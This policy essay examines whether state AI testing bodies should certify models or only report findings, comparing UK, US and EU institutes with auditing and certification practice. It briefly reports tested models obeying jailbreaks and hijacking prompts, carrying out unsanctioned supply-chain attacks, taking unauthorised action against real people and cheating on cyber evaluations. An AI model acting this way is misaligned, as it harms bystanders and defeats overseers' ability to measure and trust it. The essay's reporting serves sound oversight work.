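# Should government AI testing bodies certify models or only report what they find?

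## What a finding, a certificate and a licence each assert

Several governments now run public bodies that test the most capable AI models, often before the companies that built them release them. These planned tests, called model evaluations, examine what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might check whether a model can break into a simulated computer network, or whether a persistent user can talk it out of refusing a dangerous request. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sorted the properties worth testing into four groups: abilities that would help an attacker, abilities that could worsen social harms such as manipulation or bias, the strength of a system's safeguards and security, and tendencies that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators. Governments disagree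 about what the testers should do with the results. Testers can publish what they tried and what happened, or they can also give an approval that the public, buyers and courts may rely on.

Britain announced its government testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and is part of the science and technology department. It tests leading models before and after launch, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It is not a regulator, and its founding paper ruled out designating any system "safe".

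The American counterpart sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 NIST (2025) reported plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, shows. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, chiefly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the centre's budget at $10 million a year,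 about an eighth of the British institute's.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces a law. The Commission lists developing tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models among the office's tasks. Since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explained, the office has also been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

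### One test result, worded five ways

Suppose that a company called Tarn has built a model, Tarn-4 (both are invented), and that a government body tests how well it can attack computer networks. The testers set it 50 simulated break-ins and allow five attempts at each. Tarn-4 completes nine of the 50 at least once. Officials could put that result to the public in at least five ways, and the most modest is a finding, a statement of what they tested, how, and with what result:

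> Between 3 and 14 March, we tested the 1 March version of Tarn-4 with its safeguards switched off. We gave it five attempts at each of 50 simulated network intrusions, and it completed nine of the 50.

Anyone who ran the test or has checked the logs can state this finding. It would be false if the logs showed eight, or if the testers had used a different version or left a safeguard on by mistake. A reader may rely on it as an account of what happened in March, and nothing Tarn-4 does later can make it false. It doesn't show that Tarn-4 would still fail the other 41 tasks with fifty attempts or better supporting software. The British founding paper warned that evaluators may underestimate what a system can do in this way.

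The testers might add a threshold:

> "Tarn-4 completed 18 per cent of the intrusion tasks, below the 30 per cent at which our cyber policy calls for extra safeguards."

Tarn or a newspaper could make this comparison as well as the testers, since it requires only the finding and the policy. The comparison would be wrong if the finding were wrong, or if the finding and the policy used different measures (for example, if the policy counts ten attempts per task and the testers allowed five). It would still be correct if 30 per cent were a foolish threshold, so a reader who relies on it still has to ask who chose that number and what evidence links it to danger.

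If the 50 tasks are a random sample of all the break-ins that matter, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for Tarn-4's true success rate runs from about 10 to 31 per cent. The model scored below the line on these tasks, but its true success rate could just about be above it.

A certificate is a formal statement, by a body other than the maker, that a product meets stated requirements:

> "The Institute certifies that the 1 March version of Tarn-4 gives an unskilled person no substantial help in attacking a network, and therefore meets requirement 7 of the national cyber standard."

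The evidence is still nine break-ins out of 50, but the claim now covers what the model does for any unskilled person on any network. If one teenager shut down a hospital with substantial help from Tarn-4, the certificate would be shown to be false, while the finding would still be true.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the glossary of the two main international standards organisations, defines testing as the "determination of one or more characteristics" of an object according to a procedure. Testers may also comment on whether the results meet a requirement, such as a threshold, in their report. Certification further requires someone to review whether the tests were suitable and adequate, someone to decide whether they demonstrate that the object meets the requirements, and an independent body to issue a statement that it does. A certifier can therefore err by certifying a model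 that fails the requirement, or by certifying one that meets it when the tests did not show this.

A buyer may rely on a certificate to show that an independent body has reached a conclusion about a named requirement and stands behind it, within the scope written on the certificate and for as long as it is in force. According to ISO/IEC, the certificate is not by itself a contractual or other legal guarantee, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw it, for example when the product no longer meets the requirements. The ability to do so matters a good deal for AI, because companies keep changing models and the software around them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warned in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of an assessment. They want auditors to attach explicit conditions to each conclusion, so that it lapses automatically when a key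 assumption stops holding.

The ISO/IEC glossary has no term for a statement of conformity made by a second party, meaning one that represents the users' side. Its examples of second parties include regulators who protect consumers and government purchasing bodies. A maker's own statement is a "declaration", which is the basis for the CE mark on many European goods. "Certification" is reserved for third parties, who are independent of the provider and have no interest as users of the product. On a strict reading, then, a state institute that vouched for Tarn-4 while other departments were buying it might not be certifying it. Few people outside the standards world would draw this distinction, but the conflict of interest behind it is real.

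With a clearance, an official go-ahead for release, the subject of the sentence changes:

> "The Department has completed its review of Tarn-4 and has no objection to its release on 1 April."

Only officials who speak for the department can issue this clearance, and taken literally it describes the department's position. It would be false if the review were unfinished or if the department did object. The officials may have found nine out of 50 reassuring. They may also have reasoned that a rival's model on the market already completes 12, or they may have wanted a domestic company to launch first. Tarn may rely on the government not to block the release for now. Everyone else learns little about the model unless the department publishes the criteria it applied. A clearance also need not have a legal basis, so Tarn might have been free to release the model without one.

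A licence is a permission without which release is unlawful:

> "Under section 12 of the Act, the Authority permits Tarn to offer Tarn-4 to the public until 31 March next year, on condition that Tarn reports serious incidents within 72 hours."

An authority needs legal power to issue a licence. The licence changes Tarn's legal position, so the usual question is whether it is valid. A court might set it aside because the authority exceeded its powers or because Tarn hid test results when it applied. Customers can rely on the release being lawful and on the conditions binding the company. How much they can infer about the model depends on the Act, which might require the authority to refuse any model whose risks it judges unacceptable, or only to check that Tarn has filed the right documents.

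The consequences increase across these five statements, but the evidence does not. People chose the 30 per cent line, wrote requirement 7 and decided that the remaining risk was worth taking, and the results of the 50 tasks did not determine any of those choices. The certificate arguably makes the strongest claim of the five about the model itself, since a clearance or a licence may commit its issuer to very little about how Tarn-4 behaves.

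### How auditors word their confidence

Accountants have long had to keep findings separate from opinions, because clients like to present one as the other. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international rules for the profession, has a separate standard for reports that contain only findings, *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020). It covers "agreed-upon procedures" engagements, in which the client and the accountant agree on exactly what the accountant will check, and the accountant reports the results. The standard defines findings as factual results that another practitioner following the same procedures should be able to match. It excludes opinions, conclusions and recommendations, and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. The accountant must state in the report that further procedures might have revealed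 other matters.

The board lists "we certify" and "we verify" among the phrases that may mislead in such a report, because they imply an opinion. It also cautions against "test" and "evaluate" when the writer does not specify the nature and extent of the work. By that rule, an institute that announces only that it has "evaluated" Tarn-4 has told the public almost nothing about what it did.

Even a report without opinions involves some judgement. The IAASB tells accountants to turn down work if they know the procedures are inappropriate for its purpose, and it lists as a warning sign procedures selected to bias the reader's decision. If Tarn had chosen the 50 break-ins because it knew its model was bad at them, each finding would be true but the report would be deceptive. In the accountants' arrangement, the client acknowledges that the procedures are appropriate, and the accountant makes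 no claim about whether they are. A government institute that designs its own tests has no client to take that responsibility, so it has to defend its choice of what to test even if it gives no verdict on the model.

Assurance means justified confidence, given to someone who did not do the checking, that a claim is true. The IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013) sets out the rules for accountants who provide it. The practitioner gathers evidence, compares the subject with stated criteria and gives a conclusion, with either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner works until the risk of a wrong conclusion is acceptably low, then gives an opinion in positive form: "In our opinion, Tarn's statement that Tarn-4 meets requirement 7 is correct in all material respects." For limited assurance, the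 practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk and gives the conclusion in negative form: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Tarn's statement is materially wrong."

The two sentences sound alike to a layman, but an auditor who had looked in the wrong places could honestly sign the second. The IAASB therefore requires the work behind limited assurance to raise confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". The negative form seems to suit AI testers, who often have to report that they tried and failed to make a model do something dangerous. But it still requires criteria, so a body that has tested Tarn-4 without an agreed requirement 7 can report findings but cannot give either level of assurance.

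The IAASB also requires auditors to disclaim a conclusion, or to withdraw where the law allows, if the evidence supports neither kind of assurance and a qualified conclusion would not serve the reader. A public body with a statutory duty to approve or refuse every model by a fixed date would have neither option unless the legislature provided it.

Brundage and colleagues have tried to apply the idea of graded confidence to frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose models no more than about a year behind the best. They propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the highest, they could rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at level one and judged levels three and four not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.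 If they are right, an official who approved a model that year could not rule out that its maker had misled the testers, however the approval was worded.

### Publishing and approving are separate choices

Politicians often fail to distinguish these statements. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, explaining the purpose of the reformed American centre in May 2025. He asked "Has someone checked out this model?" and then "Is this a safe model?", and added that "we're not going to regulate it". Testers can answer the first question with a finding. Answering the second requires at least a certificate, and the promise not to regulate seems to rule out a licence. A company or a voter who heard him could have expected any of the three.

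Testing bodies differ in whether they publish their findings and whether they approve the product. All four combinations exist outside AI.

| | Approves the product | Does not approve the product |
|---|---|---|
| **Publishes its findings** | US drug reviews | US crash-test stars |
| **Keeps most findings private** | US aircraft type certificates | An accountant's agreed-upon-procedures report on a lottery draw, sent to the regulator |

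In the crash tests, government engineers run cars carrying dummies into walls. According to ABC News, the agency analyses the data, shares them with the public and sets national safety standards. Buyers use the star ratings to compare models, but the ratings are not permission to sell, so a car with a poor rating can stay on sale. The manufacturer itself certifies that the car meets the federal standards, which the ISO/IEC vocabulary calls a declaration.

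The Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, decides whether a company may market a new drug and publishes its reviewers' assessments of the drugs it approves. A doctor who thinks the agency misjudged the evidence can read those assessments. The Federal Aviation Administration publishes less about aircraft. It releases the type certificate, which approves a design, and the main operating limits, but most of the detailed test reports stay with the regulator and the manufacturer. In the lottery example from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), an accountant checks how the draw generates its data and reports the results to a regulator without giving an opinion, and the results need not be made public.

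The EU AI Office belongs in the right-hand column because it can investigate and fine companies but has no power to approve general-purpose models before release. So a body can act against a company without approving any models.

A body's place in the table can also change. The American centre used to publish its assessments of particular models. ABC News reported that by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on how safely certain systems performed no longer appeared. Yet on 24 November the centre released draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and uplift is the extra ability a person gains by using a model.) Outsiders have until 22 February to comment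 on how such tests should work, but they can do so without seeing how any particular model scored.

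## What the British and American testing bodies say their results mean

In February 2024, three months after it opened, AISI explained how it wanted people to read its results. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) mostly describes early work, but a short "note on evaluations" in it sets out almost all of the report-only position.

According to the note, the tests are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". In 2024 they covered much the same four areas as the founding paper, with misuse narrowed to chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. AISI acknowledged that other risks lay outside this agenda and that it could not test every released model. It chose models by how accessible they would be and how likely they were to have harmful capabilities, which it estimated from rough proxies such as the computing power used in training. A buyer therefore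 cannot infer anything about a model from the fact that AISI has not published on it.

The next clause repeats the founding paper's statement that the goal is not to designate any system as "safe". AISI therefore has no pass mark, so a model can neither pass nor fail.

AISI also gives no warranty that its feedback is accurate, whereas an accountant who reports on agreed-upon procedures at least vouches for the facts. The clause covers feedback to developers and is probably meant to stop a company from holding the institute responsible for something the testers missed. But AISI promises the public nothing more in the note.

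The developer decides whether to release the model, and AISI is "ultimately not responsible" for that decision. It describes itself as "not a regulator" but "a secondary check". In practice, the primary check is the developer's own testing, which no British law on frontier AI requires. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

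AISI says in the note that it keeps the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody can game the tests, and aims to publish only "a select portion" of its results. Accountants' findings are meant to be reproducible, but an outsider who doesn't know AISI's procedures has to take its word for the result. This conflicts with the rest of the note, where AISI tells readers not to place that kind of trust in it.

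In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the AI minister similarly described the institute's role as building an evidence base to inform the government's decisions (Narayan, 2026). On that account, the work is intended for the government rather than for shoppers or hospitals.

### Why AISI does not certify

AISI's stated reason is that safety testing is a young science with "virtually no established standards of best practice". That October, AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was "too nascent" for independent tests to certify a particular system, meaning to give confident assurance that it is safe.

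Much of the difficulty is getting a model to show what it can do. Testers reword their prompts, give the model extra training, bypass its safeguards and connect it to software tools, and each of these can raise its score. AISI admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker might. Results in one area are also weak evidence about another. Models varied so much across kinds of cyber task that a poor score on one could not show how much they would help with another.

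Testers also have limited time. A light round of automated tests took one to two weeks, including checks and a report, while the most thorough tests could take several weeks. Companies often want to launch sooner, so a pre-release result may reflect how long the developer was willing to wait.

"Too nascent" is a reason for not certifying yet. AISI did not argue that a state body should never certify, so its argument does not support keeping governments out of approvals permanently. Part of its plan pointed towards firmer judgements. It wanted to identify capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that should trigger protective action, and eventually to define in advance which test results would count as crossing them. Doing so would let it publish statements like the one that placed the invented Tarn-4 below a 30 per cent line.

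### From coloured models to named ones

The first technical results came out in May 2024. AISI (2024) tested five models from major companies, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The models answered more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Several solved hacking challenges meant for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. Two completed short tasks on their own, such as simple software engineering problems, but could not manage longer sequences. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and some gave harmful answers even without a jailbreak.

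These were findings in the strict sense, but readers could do little with them. A company choosing a chatbot could not avoid Purple because it did not know which model Purple was, and no other laboratory could repeat the chemistry test because the questions were private. The models were already on the market. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) mentioned that the institute had also tested a frontier model before its release, but did not name the model or give the results.

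By the end of the year AISI was naming models and describing its methods at length. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint technical report of more than 40 pages on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Although the report was joint, the two institutes ran what they called "separate but complementary tests", and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that only the American results on biology appeared.

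In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a second joint report, on OpenAI's o1. In its disclaimer, they told readers not to take the results as an indication of whether any system they had evaluated was safe. They added that they had tested a pre-release version and that an updated one might produce different findings. How well the results apply to the released product therefore depends on how much it differed from the version they tested.

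Despite the disclaimer, the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary from an advocacy group, cited the Sonnet report as evidence of "significant shortcomings" that raised "alarming questions" about AI safety. When testers decline to call any model safe, readers are still free to call it dangerous, and others will interpret the results if the testers won't.

In December 2025 AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used two years of tests to show how capabilities and safeguards were changing across the whole field rather than in single models. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, acknowledged that every system the institute had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass and that protection varied between companies. It also said that "huge strides" were under way.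 A reader who saw only the release would have had trouble telling that the vulnerability was a test finding and the "huge strides" were the government's opinion of it.

The 2026 reports are blunter about particular products. In the spring, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step cyberattack simulations. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by December two OpenAI tools had broken the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours.

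Some newer tests examine what models do without permission. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people then install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. During one of AISI's own routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved that way.

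The institute's own work suggests that the science remains unsettled. In July the institute disclosed that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also shown that giving an agent more computing power during a test changes both its measured ability and the apparent speed of progress.

In a publication on 12 October, AISI gave its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need. It now advises developers as well as reporting test results, though it still does not approve anything.

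### Ranking a rival's models

The American centre's best-known publications are about Chinese models. Under the Commerce Department's plan of June 2025, CAISI was to evaluate both American and "adversary" systems, and to look for malign foreign influence in the latter. That September, NIST announced the centre's evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in which it compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

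The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions designed to hijack them. The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

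The ranking itself is still only reporting. If one model complies with 94 requests in a hundred and another with eight, anyone can say which complied more often, and a business about to build on DeepSeek would want to know. The verdict came from the choice of what to count and from how officials interpreted the totals. CAISI counted the narratives of one foreign political party, a measure on which American models were always likely to do better. NIST put "shortcomings and risks" in its headline, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. That is advice to buyers, from a department whose job includes promoting American industry. It had much the same effect as refusing DeepSeek a certificate, although CAISI had never set a standard for DeepSeek to meet.

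Officials can compare models without going that far. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A reader can use those numbers to argue that China is behind or that it is catching up. In a joint preliminary assessment published in July 2026, AISI and CAISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

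All these Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the institutes can test them without asking the developer. But they need the company's agreement to see a closed American model before its release. A government can therefore publish most freely about its rivals' products. This imbalance in the public record grew when CAISI stopped releasing its assessments in 2026.

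### How developers cite the tests

Developers like to mention government tests when they launch a model. When Anthropic announced the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it said that the American and British institutes had tested the model. In the next sentence, it gave its own conclusion that its existing level of protection was still appropriate. Both statements were accurate, but the institutes did not publish their results until 19 November, four weeks after the release. Until then, the public knew that two governments had tested the model and that it was on sale, and could easily have assumed that the tests had led to the release.

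The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet had raised a similar problem a few months earlier. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the launch, quotes Anthropic's model card, the technical summary that accompanies a release. According to the card, AISI had tested "a near-final model" and shared its results with the American institute, and METR, a non-profit that studies what models can do on their own, had made "an initial exploration". The post suggests that AISI probably received only the shallowest kind of access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything better. It also points out that users with more time might later draw out dangerous abilities that such a test had missed. The suspicion about access was a guess based on what Anthropic had left out, and full results with a description of the access would have made guessing unnecessary.

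In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024), METR asked people not to think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described the projects as informal pilots or research collaborations. Under non-disclosure agreements, METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed to consider its results when deciding whether to release the models. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

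AISI has done better on some of these points, since it publishes its results, including unwelcome ones, and has far more staff. But its tests still have no formal role in a developer's decision, and a government's name in a launch post probably reassures people more than a small non-profit's does. METR published its correction under its own name, where a curious reader could find it, while AISI's equivalent is a disclaimer in a technical report that few readers of a launch post will open.

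### Access that others can withdraw

Even a body that only reports its findings needs access to models. In the *Fourth progress report*, the institute's chair wrote of "real engagement" from leading companies on testing before release. But according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons science committee found that year that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models before launch, despite an agreement at the 2023 summit. The committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused access.

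The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected to the voluntary arrangement at about the same time. It argued, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, that AISI could see a model only if the company agreed, and that companies could game the tests, for instance by training a model on the test questions or choosing which evaluations to use.

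In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credited AISI with using voluntary access to find dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but warned that it depends on the companies' goodwill. AISI's reports on GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 are evidence that this dependence has not made it lenient, since they must have been unwelcome to OpenAI and Anthropic. The evidence is not conclusive, because outsiders cannot see what AISI chose not to publish.

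On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

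Officials gave two reasons that don't quite match. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A senior official gave Politico a reason closer to ownership, saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The security reason would justify a delay of days or weeks while engineers fixed weaknesses, but the claim of ownership has no obvious time limit.

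The Trump administration reportedly soon backed down. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House. AISI had no legal power to contest the original request and would have none if the administration renewed it.

The British government has concluded that it should avoid putting this access at risk. In late September it still sounded open to legislation. Narayan (2026), a letter to the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that no single country could pass such a law on its own. He feared that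 Britain would take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin reported a similar worry among officials, who think AISI could lose its early view of American tools if Britain created a new regulator.

Reynolds was answering Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, among others. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the day before, Metreweli had called for independent testing before release to become an established requirement, and had compared it with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Byrne argues that Parliament can set terms for any AI sold in Britain, wherever the developer is based. The government would rather use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek common rules on technical standards, transparency and independent verification.

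Reynolds and Byrne disagree mainly about whether companies would give up British customers, or cut off AISI, to avoid a compulsory test. September's events partly support Reynolds, because they showed how easily early access can disappear. But they also count against him, because Britain nearly lost that access even though it had no law requiring tests.

Parliament could require developers to submit models for testing before release and still have AISI only publish its findings, without approving the models. Byrne's committee listed powers of access to models and powers to halt a release as separate gaps in British law.

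## How the United States came to clear models without published criteria

AISI publishes findings but does not approve models. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, American officials held back two frontier models and then cleared them for release without publishing their test results or the standard they had applied.

On its first day, the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era requirement for companies to submit safety tests to the government, which the administration considered overly burdensome. Its attitude shifted after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)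 described this as a sharp change from putting rapid innovation first.

That month Kevin Hassett, one of President Trump's economic advisers, compared testing AI models to approving drugs. Within two months, AI companies were waiting for something like Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval, but no agency was publishing its reviewers' assessments the way the FDA does.

### The order of 2 June

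Less than two weeks before Trump signed the executive order that followed, he postponed a ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. Officials also softened the final version, cutting the review period from the 90 days they had contemplated to 30, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review process. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies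 that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order therefore sets a secret threshold for starting a review and no standard for ending it. Trump did not specify what a model must show by day 30, or what happens if officials dislike what they find. These omissions make sense in a voluntary scheme where nobody approves anything, but they became a problem once officials began asking companies to wait.

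In section 3(c), Trump added that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licence, but it doesn't forbid them to use other laws. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already had, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

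*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators, noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model and that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. It also noted that the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public transparency. CAISI had published some of its results anyway.

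On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop. Gizmodo's summary of the story linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. He accepted that the NSA had a part to play but argued that open findings help other researchers, and he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The publications he praised were all about Chinese models, most recently a report of 1 May on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so they are weak evidence of how Washington would treat unfavourable findings about an American model.

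### Fable 5, withdrawn and then approved

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on the day of the Journal's report. It offered Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that before launch, the American government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. No tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

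On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a government directive under export control law. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

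The letter did not detail the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had reported. The company considered the bypass narrow and said that other public models could already do everything Fable 5 had done in the demonstration. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several less capable models had reproduced the results in its own tests. Outsiders had no government account of the evidence to compare with the company's.

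Anthropic also objected to the standard it inferred the government was using. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that one narrow bypass justifies a recall would halt nearly every new release. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a transparent process based in statute. Officials and the company could have agreed on every fact about the bypass and still disagreed about whether to withdraw the model. Because the government had published no threshold, customers could not tell whether Fable 5 had failed a test or the government had changed what it would tolerate.

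Anthropic later acknowledged that neither the industry nor governments had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort a real attack would need, and how easily other people could discover it. The Amazon bypass would presumably score low on the first measure if weaker models could match the results. But the companies writing this standard would also be subject to it, which is a reason for someone else to set the cut-off.

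On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but he did not publish the analysis. Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that it was unclear which changes had satisfied his department, particularly on access by foreigners. They were the subject of the original directive and could now use Fable 5 again.

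Anthropic's explanation was that it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a shared voluntary standard for the industry. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. According to Noqta, a Tunisian technology site, Lutnick warned in his letter that the controls could return if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its promises. If so, the approval was conditional,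 and customers knew about the conditions mainly from Anthropic, which had to meet them.

The nearest thing to a published test result is one sentence in Anthropic's announcement. In it, the company said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Readers had only Anthropic's word for this and could not see the tests behind it. The sentence also doesn't explain why the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, pulled the model. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, its opinion cannot have been the reason. The public record does not establish what the reason was. Other agencies may have had different evidence, or officials may have acted before CAISI finished its work.

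### GPT-5.6, held back and then released

On 25 June, while Anthropic's case was still unresolved, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that the White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios knew of no earlier case in which the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick had spoken to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the day before, and a source told Axios that he wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" the model.

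OpenAI announced the limited preview on 26 June. The company sent officials the names of customers, and officials gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI presented this as a voluntary, short-term step and said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

The only public threshold was OpenAI's own. The company said that Sol, the most powerful version, had not reached the "Cyber Critical" level in its internal safety policy. In tests on two web browsers, Sol had found the beginnings of an attack but had not produced a working one. The government evidently wanted more than that, and a source told Axios that it had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. That term is a comparison with another company's product, and OpenAI could hardly have designed its safeguards to meet such a standard.

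The administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch on 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* on the end of the restrictions. CAISI had run further tests, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Late that night, OpenAI announced that the model would go on general sale two days later.

A White House official disputed the report. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Lutnick had announced a week earlier that his office had approved Fable 5. Both statements can be true, since Fable 5 was under a legal order and GPT-5.6 was only the subject of a request. But the denial fits poorly with the source's account of what Lutnick wanted from OpenAI.

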